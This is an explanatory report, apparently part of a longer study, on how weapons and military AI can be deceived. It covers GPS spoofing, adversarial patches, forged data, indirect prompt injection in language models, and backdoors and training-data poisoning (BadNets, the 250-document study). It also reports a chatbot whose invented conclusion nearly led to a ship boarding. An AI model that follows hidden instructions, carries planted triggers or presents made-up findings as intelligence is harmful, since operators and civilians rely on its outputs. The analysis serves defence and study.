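In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys took a similar device aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. The experiment took place about 30 miles off the Italian coast, according to UT Austin. The briefcase-sized spoofer transmitted from the upper deck towards the ship's GPS antennas, so the experiment did not test a long-range attack.

A ship's compass and speed log measure its heading and its speed through the water. Currents and wind also carry the ship sideways, and the crew usually works out this drift by comparing the satellite position with the position expected from heading and speed. If the satellite position is false and changes slowly, the difference looks like an ocean current.

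The captain tried to keep the yacht within 200 metres of a planned line. The spoofer first moved the apparent position sideways at 0.5 metres per second. Whenever the display showed the yacht leaving the line, the captain corrected its course, which took the yacht's true position away from the line in the other direction. When the yacht was 200 metres off the line, the spoofer increased the drift to 2 metres per second. At 700 metres, the spoofer held the offset constant, and the yacht continued parallel to its planned course. UT Austin reports that spoofing, unlike jamming, set off no alarms on the navigation equipment.

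Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed. It used a Kalman filter to compare the satellite position with the ship's heading and speed every 250 seconds. They ran the series of tests from five different starting times, and none caught the gentle drift before the yacht was 200 metres off course. At 0.5 metres per second, the drift covers that distance in less than seven minutes, which leaves time for only one or two tests. Four of the five series caught the faster drift before the yacht was 700 metres off course. The speed log was out of order during the experiment, so Bhatti and Humphreys assumed a constant speed of 15 knots.

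More frequent tests would not have solved the problem, because over a short interval the false movement is too small to stand out from ordinary disturbances. Over a long interval the movement is easier to see, but the ship may already be in danger. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that the best interval was about 100 minutes for a ship that can safely stray 3 kilometres from its course and whose crew accepts one false alarm a month. Even at that interval, the worst-case attack would go undetected about two-thirds of the time. The figure was above 90 per cent for a ship that could stray only 400 metres, and close to zero for one that could stray 7 kilometres.

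Bhatti and Humphreys contrast spoofing with the accidental loss of GPS signal that led the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to run aground near Nantucket in 1995. The ship's GPS antenna cable had come loose, and the unit switched to estimating the position from heading and speed. The crew didn't notice, and the ship was 31 kilometres off course when it grounded. Shipbuilders responded with clearer warnings of signal loss and with spare GPS units. But a spoofing attack causes no apparent signal loss, and the spare unit receives the same false signals as the main one.

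A munition is in some ways harder to mislead than the yacht, because it moves faster, travels for less time, and has an inertial unit that may provide a stricter check than a compass and a speed log. But it has no captain who might notice that it is off course, and the depot in the example is only 400 metres from the village, so a small position error could be enough to make it hit the village.

### The capture of the RQ-170

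Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 Sentinel in December 2011 was one reason the drone test drew interest. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was operating the surveillance drone when its controllers lost contact with it, and Iran later displayed it in apparently good condition. President Obama acknowledged the loss and asked for the aircraft back.

Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. Shepard and colleagues quote an Iranian engineer who said Iran jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it switch to an autopilot that would guide it back to its base in Afghanistan. He said false GPS coordinates then made it land in Iran as if it had reached the base.

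American officials said they had no indication that hostile fire had brought the drone down, and a retired US general later attributed the landing to a problem with the aircraft. The drone's condition is inconclusive evidence. An analyst at the time thought it looked too intact to have had an engine or navigation failure, but he considered either an attack or a glitch in the command system possible. Some American officials claimed that the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it.

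The Iranian account faces two technical objections. The RQ-170 should have used encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit, and some American engineers said that it navigated mainly by its inertial system. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" but mention a conjecture that could answer the first objection. If the drone was programmed to use civil GPS whenever it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones. Nobody has shown publicly that it was programmed this way. Shrestha and colleagues present the spoofing as established fact, which goes further than the public evidence. The Texas tests cannot confirm the spoofing because the equipment used only civil signals.

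### Ukraine and the Gulf

Spoofing has since become common near war zones, often as a defence against drones. In 2026 the shipping-data company Lloyd's List Intelligence reported the most intense and frequent signs of it in the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov, Russian ports on the Baltic and the Arctic Ocean, and the Red Sea near Sudan. It also reported that spoofing had become harder to detect over the previous year. This evidence comes from the positions that ships broadcast, which some crews falsify themselves. It is also only indirect evidence of the signals that nearby drones and weapons receive.

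There is less public evidence about the weapons. Radionavigation Laboratory's *GPS jamming and Spoofing from Space* (2024) quotes the trade publication SpaceNews on regular press reports that jamming and spoofing had degraded American weapons overseas. In 2025, Ukraine's air force often gave a single daily total for the Russian drones it had shot down or suppressed electronically, which doesn't show how many followed false signals and how many lost the real ones. The design of Ukrainian drones also suggests that satellite navigation is unreliable at the front, since the software kits that Wilson and Donnelly describe can fly the last stretch to the target without it.

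The better-known public cases in the Gulf region involve ships. Lloyd's List Intelligence concluded that spoofing had probably diverted the British tanker *Stena Impero* into Iranian waters before Iranian forces seized it in 2019. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz while interference was disrupting satellite navigation in the area. The United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, but that doesn't establish whether false signals contributed. These cases show that the danger exists in the region, but not how often it causes guided weapons to miss.

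### Protecting the satellite signal

Encryption prevents an attacker without the key from generating valid military signals. It doesn't prevent the attacker from jamming signals or rebroadcasting genuine ones, because neither requires reading the code. A weapon that switches to civil signals when an enemy jams the military ones also loses the protection of encryption.

A secret key shared by millions of civil users would soon leak. Digital signatures avoid this problem because everyone can check them but only the satellite operator can produce them. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues could cite only proposals for adding signatures to civil GPS. Galileo, the European system, began offering signed navigation data in July 2025. The signature shows that the message is genuine, but the position also depends on when the signal arrives, so rebroadcasting a genuine signal could still mislead a receiver.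 The GPS proposals of 2012 also left five minutes between checks of each signal, during which the yacht's gentle drift would have reached 150 metres.

A receiver can also examine the signals themselves. A power meter may reveal a spoofer whose signals are much stronger than the satellites'. If the false signals are only slightly stronger, the receiver can look for the distortion that the real ones cause in its measurements. Reflections from buildings and terrain cause similar distortion, and Shepard and colleagues note that the two are particularly hard to tell apart when the receiver is moving.

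Genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky, whereas a single spoofer's signals come from one direction. Some directional antennas detect this difference. Others combine several antenna elements to make the receiver much less sensitive in the direction of the interference. Bhatti and Humphreys considered a two-antenna detector especially promising for ships, where size and cost matter less than on a small drone. According to Sail-World, two Cornell University researchers spent a week on a follow-up voyage of the *White Rose of Drachs* testing a detector against the Texas spoofer.

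An attacker can make directional antennas less effective by using several transmitters, because an array with *n* elements can normally suppress no more than *n* − 1 separate sources. The attacker might also transmit from above. The Radionavigation Laboratory in Texas reports that its director, Todd Humphreys, said in 2024 that there was "every reason to believe" China's navigation satellites could imitate American and European signals. This is his judgement of what the satellites could do, not evidence that China has used them this way.

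### Navigating without satellites

The errors of an inertial unit grow quickly without satellite corrections. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres. The error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. More accurate units drift much less, but they are too expensive for many small drones.

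An attacker may also be able to disturb the inertial unit with sound. The gyroscopes in small drones usually contain a vibrating mass on a chip. When the drone turns, the mass moves slightly sideways, and the chip calculates the rate of rotation from this movement. Sound at the mass's natural frequency can move it in the same way, so the gyroscope registers a rotation that isn't happening. In 2015, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, made a small drone crash by playing such sound from a speaker mounted on it. An attacker on the ground would need far more acoustic power, and the frequency differs between gyroscope models. Designers can enclose the gyroscopes in damping material or install models with different natural frequencies, though both add weight or cost.

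Other orientation sensors are also vulnerable. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes an experiment in which electromagnetic interference with a ship's heading sensor made the radar picture jitter and turn wildly. The radar itself was working, but it relied on the heading sensor to orient the picture.

Visual and terrain navigation compares what the drone's sensors observe with a stored map. Radio signals cannot spoof a camera image, and matching a distinctive road junction to the map can correct an inertial estimate that has drifted. The method works badly over open water, in fog, or where bombardment has changed the landscape. It also depends on the map, which an intruder may have altered before launch. Shrestha and colleagues add that subtly altered inputs can deceive learned models used for navigation.

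### Checking one sensor against another

Even a small drone has several sensors whose readings can be compared. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers, satellite receivers and barometers as common equipment. Wright recommends combining different sensors and training software on large amounts of normal data, so that it can recognise unusual behaviour and distinguish attacks from natural causes such as rain or ageing parts. He concedes that countermeasures work only as far as engineers can model the threat, and only until the adversary changes methods.

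Such comparisons help most when the sensors are independent and accurate. On a ship, radar echoes from the coast are a good check on GPS, but tides and imprecise charts often cause a mismatch when nothing is wrong, so many crews don't trust the check. Comparing radar with the positions that other ships broadcast is an even weaker check, since those positions usually come from satellite receivers too. Bhatti and Humphreys also warn that a more capable attacker could deceive GPS, radar and sonar together so that their readings match. This would take much more equipment and knowledge than attacking GPS alone.

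The designers must also decide what the munition should do when its sensors disagree. If it aborts at once, the village is safer, but an enemy can protect his trucks just by causing a disagreement. If it ignores the satellites and continues on its inertial unit, a short interruption does little harm. But after ten minutes with the accelerometer error above, its position estimate could be wrong by more than four times the distance between the depot and the village.

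## Inputs made to mislead target recognition

A munition with an exact position fix can still attack the wrong object, because its recogniser classifies objects only from the image it receives. The enemy can change that image by painting or covering its trucks, or by placing decoys beside them, without touching the munition or transmitting a signal.

### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each pixel has a brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. One filter may produce large totals at vertical edges and another at dark circles. The network sets negative totals to zero and passes the rest to the next layer, whose filters respond to combinations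 of these features.

The last layer computes a weighted sum *z* for each category, and a formula such as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a *z* of 2 gives 0.88.

During training, a loss function *J*(*x*, *y*) measures how badly the scores for an image *x* fit its correct label *y*. Training changes the weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to make the loss large. Formally, he looks for a change *δ* that maximises

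*J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

The resulting image *x* + *δ* is an adversarial input. The limit *ε* keeps the change small enough that a person would still give the image its original label. To cause a particular mistake, such as classifying an ambulance as an army truck, an attacker instead minimises the loss for the false label.

### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear recogniser, which has only one layer:

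*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers *z* by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so together they lower it by 1.0. If *z* was 0.5, the truck's score falls from 0.62 to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the munition no longer recognises the truck. In an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels, each pixel changes by two or three levels, which few people would notice.

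Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes lighter or darker, the total shift in *z* has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The truck's score stays at 0.62. A random shift of 1.0 would be 100 standard deviations from the average, so no realistic number of tests with noisy images would produce one. If the weights stay the same size, the chosen shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the random shift only with the square root of that number, so a camera with more pixels widens the gap between them.

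Real recognisers have many layers and are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly. The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can also show how the score depends on each pixel. An attacker with a copy of the model can use this to make his image more misleading in small steps. Without a copy, he can train a substitute on similar images and design his image against that, because inputs that mislead one model often mislead another, though less reliably. He may also be able to recover the real model from an unexploded munition.

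### Printed patches seen from the air

An attacker on a battlefield controls the surface of his truck, but not the light, distance or camera angle, so he can't adjust every pixel the camera records. He usually limits the area he changes instead of how much each pixel changes. This produces a patch, a printed pattern that may look garish to a person. To make the patch work in varied conditions, his software pastes it into many images at different sizes, angles and brightness levels, and adjusts the pattern to get the best average result.

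Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare how adversarial patches perform on a computer and outdoors. The target was YOLOv3, an older object detector that they had trained on overhead pictures of cars. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and another consisted of printed strips on the ground around the car. The patches were designed with full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy may not have.

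In the computer test, the optimised roof patch cut the detector's average precision, which measures how well it finds vehicles without raising false alarms, from 56 per cent to 6 per cent. A random pattern in the same place cut it to 20 per cent. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, but by this measure the random pattern caused a drop more than two-thirds as large. The difference was larger in the detector's confidence that an object was present, which fell by 73 per cent with the optimised pattern and 29 per cent with the random one.

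The outdoor results show the detector's average confidence with the patch as a fraction of its confidence without the patch, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Each range in the table covers two tests.

| Site and height | Patch | Conditions | Fraction of confidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.20–0.26 |
| Side street, 40 m | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.25–0.29 |
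| Side street, 40 m | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.29–0.34 |
| Side street, 40 m | Ground | Parked, sun | 0.43–0.75 |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.21 |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.51–0.75 |

The table's caption cites an earlier study by Du and colleagues, so these may not be new measurements. The abstract gives only the range 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof patch and omits the much weaker results from the car park in sunlight. If the detector's confidence in a car was 0.9 without a patch, a fraction of 0.25 reduces it to about 0.23, but a fraction of 0.75 leaves it at about 0.68, still above a threshold of 0.5.

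In the shade, the roof patch worked about as well from 60 metres as from 40. Sunlight seems to have mattered more than the extra distance, although the two sites also differed in other ways. The ground strips were the strongest design in computer tests, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, but outdoors they were weaker than the roof patch.

Woo and Lee simulated rain, snow and fog on a computer. Without a patch, this weather reduced the detector's precision from 56 to 34 per cent, and adding the roof patch reduced it to 7 per cent. They conclude that including weather in the design of a patch doesn't help. That is true for the detector's confidence, but the patches designed with weather did slightly better by average precision in every comparison.

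A loitering munition might first detect a truck from much further away than 60 metres. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, the roof sheet is about 24 by 17 pixels. At 20 centimetres per pixel, it is about 6 by 4, and most of the pattern disappears. A flat roof patch seen from 30 degrees above the horizon also takes up half the area in the image that it does from directly overhead.

The munition also images the truck repeatedly. If a patch hides the truck in 90 per cent of images, and the results are independent, the chance that it hides the truck in all of 20 images is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The real chance is higher because successive images resemble each other. Still, a patch that hides a truck must work throughout the patrol, whereas a false target may need to deceive the recogniser only once. Requiring several detections in a row before an attack makes false targets harder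 to create, but it also makes real ones easier to hide.

### Heat and radar

Many munitions also have infrared cameras, which record heat radiation. The radiation from a surface depends on its temperature and its emissivity, which is how readily it radiates at a given temperature. A printed colour pattern has little effect on the infrared image unless the inks differ in emissivity.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists several ways to mislead these detectors. Researchers have used boards with small bulbs, clothing with patches of insulating material, and boards made of materials with different emissivity. The bulbs and the clothing fooled pedestrian detectors, and the clothing did so from several angles. These experiments concern people near a camera, so the results may not apply to a truck with a hot engine seen from a moving aircraft.

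Heat is difficult to control precisely. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), the sharp edges of a thermal pattern blur and its temperatures drift. The paper proposes a surface that changes its emissivity electrically at a constant temperature, so that the pattern can adapt to the scene. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that existing methods may require a new calculation, or even a new physical patch, for each use. It concludes that they don't yet fully achieve a pattern that both works for any target and survives bending and movement.

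There is even less evidence for synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image and works through cloud and at night. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, nobody had physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on target recognition that uses this kind of radar. The attacks that researchers in this field call physical are simulations. Most of them model corner reflectors, which are metal plates set at right angles to send a radar beam back towards its source. Armies have long used these reflectors as ordinary decoys.

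### Comparison with ordinary decoys

An ordinary decoy doesn't depend on the details of any model. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The copies had to convince people watching drone video. A decoy that looks right to a person will probably also get a high score from a recogniser trained on labelled photographs.

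Crude changes can also hide real equipment from software. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. This is an official's remark rather than a published test, but it fits the results for the random sheet of paper.

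A patch is lighter and cheaper than a full-size replica, and an army can print thousands. But it may stop working when the opponent retrains its recognition software, and the army using it won't know. A replica with the right shape, a heater and a few corner reflectors will keep working through many software updates. For an army that wants to save its trucks, decoys and netting still look like the safer investment. Patches help most where the enemy's software is known and no person checks the images.

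The danger to civilians depends on whether an attack lowers or raises a vehicle's score. If it hides an army truck by lowering the score, the munition may find nothing to attack, or it may keep searching and find the baker's truck, if that has entered the permitted area. An enemy who wants to cause an outrage could instead raise the score of a civilian vehicle. Woo and Lee tested only attacks that lower the score, but Braunegg and colleagues tried to create false detections in *APRICOT* (2020), a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. They found it hard to keep a patch working in uncontrolled settings, though it was possible when the designers knew the detector, and sometimes when they did not.

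### Defences and the attacks designed against them

Adversarial training includes altered images in the training data, with their correct labels. At each step, the developers search for the most harmful change within the limit *ε*, then adjust the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. Madry and colleagues tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), using small pictures in ten categories, including trucks and aircraft. Their model classified 87 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but only about 46 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 256 levels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues raised the second figure to 74 per cent. Their model still misclassified about one altered picture in four, and the training gives little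 assurance against larger changes, such as a patch.

Many other defences have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Blurring each image before it reaches the recogniser, for example, stops attacks designed for the recogniser alone, but an attacker who includes the blurring in his calculations can often find new ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 published defences they examined, although most of the original papers had tried to test against attacks tailored to the defence. A defence's success rate against old patches is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work against an enemy who has studied it.

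Certified robustness replaces such tests with a proof. For the linear recogniser the proof is simple, because no permitted change can lower *z* by more than 1.0. If *z* is at least 1.0 above the threshold, the decision is safe from every attack within the limit. For large networks, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used random noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The software makes many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a fraction *p* of the copies (above one half) would give that answer, no change shorter than

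*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.64. The barely visible change in the linear example has a length of 1.0, so this certificate would not cover it. A patch that alters 1,200 of the 10,000 pixels by 0.5 has a length of about 17.

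Other certificates deal with patches directly. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the answers agree. On a standard set of photographs, it guaranteed the correct answer for 62 per cent of images against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. The roof sheet in Woo and Lee's comparison is 1 square metre, about 12 per cent of a typical car seen from above. Once the car fills the munition's view, the sheet is six times the patch area that the guarantee covers.

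A further defence is to combine sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera may not affect an infrared image. The benefit depends on whether the munition needs one detection or both. Suppose a patch reduces the camera's chance of detecting a truck to 20 per cent, while the infrared sensor still detects it 90 per cent of the time. If the sensors are independent, the munition finds the truck 92 per cent of the time when either detection is enough, but only 18 per cent of the time when it needs both. Requiring both is safer for civilians, however, because it produces fewer false targets. If each sensor has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the munition registers a false target in 0.25 per cent of cases when it needs both detections, compared with almost 10 per cent when either is enough.

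The attacker may also deceive both sensors at once. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the group that built the board of bulbs later extended its work to attack infrared and visible-light detectors together. Such an attack is harder, but the calculation no longer holds because it assumes that the sensors fail independently.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has paid for much of the work on testing such defences. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, published the Armory test platform, tools for generating attacks and evaluating defences, and the APRICOT photographs. These let other researchers repeat a test and attack a defence with knowledge of its design, but they don't show how a fielded weapon performs.

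DARPA's later programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to address that gap. DARPA plans to have a specialist team attack military ground and air systems as an enemy might, using physical objects, altered inputs, cyber-attacks and electronic warfare. The announcement describes the programme's methods and aims but gives no success rates.

### Forged data in decision support

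A decision-support system can receive false inputs through many channels besides a camera. In *The Data Is the Target*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Probasco (2026) warns that armies will attack the data that such systems analyse. These systems are generally more effective with more data, as Homeland Security Newswire's shortened repost of the essay explains, so armies have a reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public sources. An enemy may be unable to alter a military satellite's images but can publish a synthetic photograph or plant a forged shipping document.

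Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a similar concern among American officials, who expect AI to make an already murky information environment worse. Even an imperfect forgery can mislead a system if it arrives by several routes. Suppose an analyst begins with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a certain ship carries weapons parts. Three reports then arrive, each 20 times more likely if the suspicion is true than if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds become 20³ to 1,000, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If all three repeat the same document, they count as one report, and the probability is only 2 per cent. Software that treats copies as separate confirmations will therefore reach 89 per cent from a single forgery. An enemy can encourage this error by posting the same story on many websites.

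ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat its propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular civilian chatbots citing the network's sites, but this doesn't show that it has influenced any military assessment.

Checking where each item of data came from would help more than judging whether it looks real. Digital signatures can show that an image file has not changed since a known camera or satellite recorded it, but not that a tank in the image is real. Most public data is unsigned, and an army that discarded all unsigned data would lose useful evidence.

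### The Chinese vessel

As an example of the risks of combining sources, Probasco's essay says that the US military recently nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The story comes from a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which describes an intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran.

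According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a summary of CNN's account, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the standard format, then sent it out, and commanders treated it like any other report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials took a closer look and stopped the operation.

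None of these accounts reports that anyone tampered with the data. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. If so, the fault was random, and every document the chatbot read may have been genuine. Combining sources may have made the mistake more convincing, but the reports don't show that it caused the mistake. The destination the essay gives for the ship is also doubtful. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound or what it was really carrying. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment.

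The incident is still relevant to deliberate attacks, because a forged manifest could have followed the same path. The standard format hid how weak the evidence was, and the check came only after the operation had begun. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the US armed forces have no common rules for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control. Humans stopped the operation in this case, but they had time to reread the report.

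### Hidden instructions in text

Language models can also fail by following instructions in a document they were given to analyse. An operator may ask a model to summarise any signs of an attack in a captured memo. The model receives the request and the memo as one sequence of text. If the memo contains an instruction to leave a certain depot out of the summary, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The instruction can be invisible to people, for example if it is written in white letters on a white page.

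ExecutiveGov reports experiments in which such instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and let researchers hijack a smart home through an AI assistant. It also says that attackers can hide the instructions in images as well as documents, and that the Pentagon gives its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil. The article promotes an industry conference, and its examples are civilian. They show that the technique works on widely used models, so it is a plausible danger for military ones, but they do not show that an enemy has used it in war.

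The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only more serious consequences. This is convincing for decoys and forged documents, but less so for hidden instructions. Attackers have long inserted commands into ordinary programs through data fields, but programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models, which have to understand a document to summarise it.

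Training a model to ignore such instructions has the same weakness as the image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against hidden instructions and related tricks, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The papers introducing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero.

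Designers can also limit what a deceived model can do. A model that reads captured documents can do its job without permission to edit a no-strike list or send orders to a drone. Withholding those permissions prevents the most direct harm, but even a model with no permissions can write a false summary. Someone has to open the original document to catch the error, and staff who have about a minute for each recommendation will seldom do so.

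## Faults planted in a model through its training

An enemy can also mislead the recogniser long before the munition flies by tampering with its training data. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

### Poisoning that lowers accuracy and poisoning that doesn't

Crude poisoning reduces a model's overall accuracy. If an attacker swaps labels at random, some tractors are labelled as army trucks and some army trucks as tractors, so the model is trained on contradictory examples. ExecutiveGov relays a research finding that poisoning 3 per cent of the training data cut accuracy by 11 per cent. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out that developers can detect such an attack in testing because accuracy drops. They may not recognise the drop as the result of sabotage, since innocent labelling errors can affect as much as 30 per cent of a data set.

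A narrower attack makes the model give wrong answers for only one category. If the enemy's truck appears in 2 per cent of the test images and the recogniser misses it every time, overall accuracy falls by just two percentage points. Developers who calculate a separate score for each category will still find the fault, because the score for that truck will be zero.

A backdoor can leave even the separate scores almost unchanged. The model behaves normally until it receives an image containing a trigger, then gives the answer the attacker chose.

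### How a recogniser learns a backdoor

Suppose the enemy wants the munition to ignore any of his trucks that has a blue tarpaulin with a white cross on its roof. An accomplice at a company that labels training images copies some pictures of army trucks, adds the tarpaulin on a computer, labels the copies "civilian vehicle" and mixes them with the genuine images. The developers then train the recogniser as usual. Most of the army trucks in the training images are labelled "army truck", but those with the tarpaulin are labelled "civilian vehicle". To fit all the labels, the network has to give the tarpaulin more weight than the shape of the truck.

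A simplified recogniser shows why its normal performance survives. Let *u* be the evidence for an army truck in the rest of the image. Let *t* be 1 if the tarpaulin is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *v* be the weight that the model gives it:

*z* = *u* + *vt*

The score *s* is again 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The label *y* is 1 for "army truck" and 0 otherwise. After each image, training changes *v* in proportion to (*y* − *s*)*t*. In an unaltered image *t* is 0, so *v* stays the same. An altered image is labelled 0 but at first scores high, so it lowers *v*. The altered images also lower *u* slightly, but the far more numerous unaltered truck images raise it again.

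If *u* is 3 for a typical army truck, the truck scores 0.95 without the tarpaulin. Once *v* has reached −6, adding the tarpaulin lowers *z* to −3 and the score to 0.05, so the munition flies past.

If the army tests the recogniser on 10,000 new images before accepting it, and a tarpaulin like this appears by accident in one image in a million, the test has a 1 per cent chance of including one. Even then, the tarpaulin would add only one mistake to the 500 that a recogniser with 95 per cent accuracy makes anyway. A larger test of the same kind would hardly help, because the testers would have to guess the trigger to find the fault.

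The printed patches described earlier exploit weaknesses that a model already has, so the attacker has to calculate the pattern. An attacker who uses a backdoor chooses the pattern before planting it, and can make the pattern as plain as he likes.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced this attack in *BadNets* (2017). They considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network, tests it on images the company has never seen, and accepts it if it is accurate enough.

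"BadNets" first attacked a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is dark in ordinary images. The paper tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. On ordinary images, the error rate never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. With the trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer for at most 0.09 per cent of images. The attack still worked when altered images made up only 10 per cent of the training data.

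The second network found and classified traffic signs, using 8,612 American road images. Gu and colleagues trained versions that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a certain sticker on it, about the size of a Post-it note.

| Sticker | Average accuracy without sticker (%) | Accuracy on speed-limit signs without sticker (%) | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits (%) |
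|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three versions of the network would pass a validation test. That is true of a test of average accuracy, but in the version trained with the bomb sticker, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. A customer who had set a minimum accuracy for each category might have rejected that version, but would not have known why it was worse.

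They also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This is a single photograph, but it shows that a trigger added digitally to training images can sometimes work as a physical object.

The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training process, and in some of the digit tests Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to make the attack work. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) distinguishes such an attacker from one who can only alter the data. An army that trains its own recogniser on purchased images faces only the second, weaker kind.

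### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of how much data such an attacker has to alter. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the company Anthropic, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, learned from either half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

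Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase among the ordinary training texts. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1 per cent. For these models, 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

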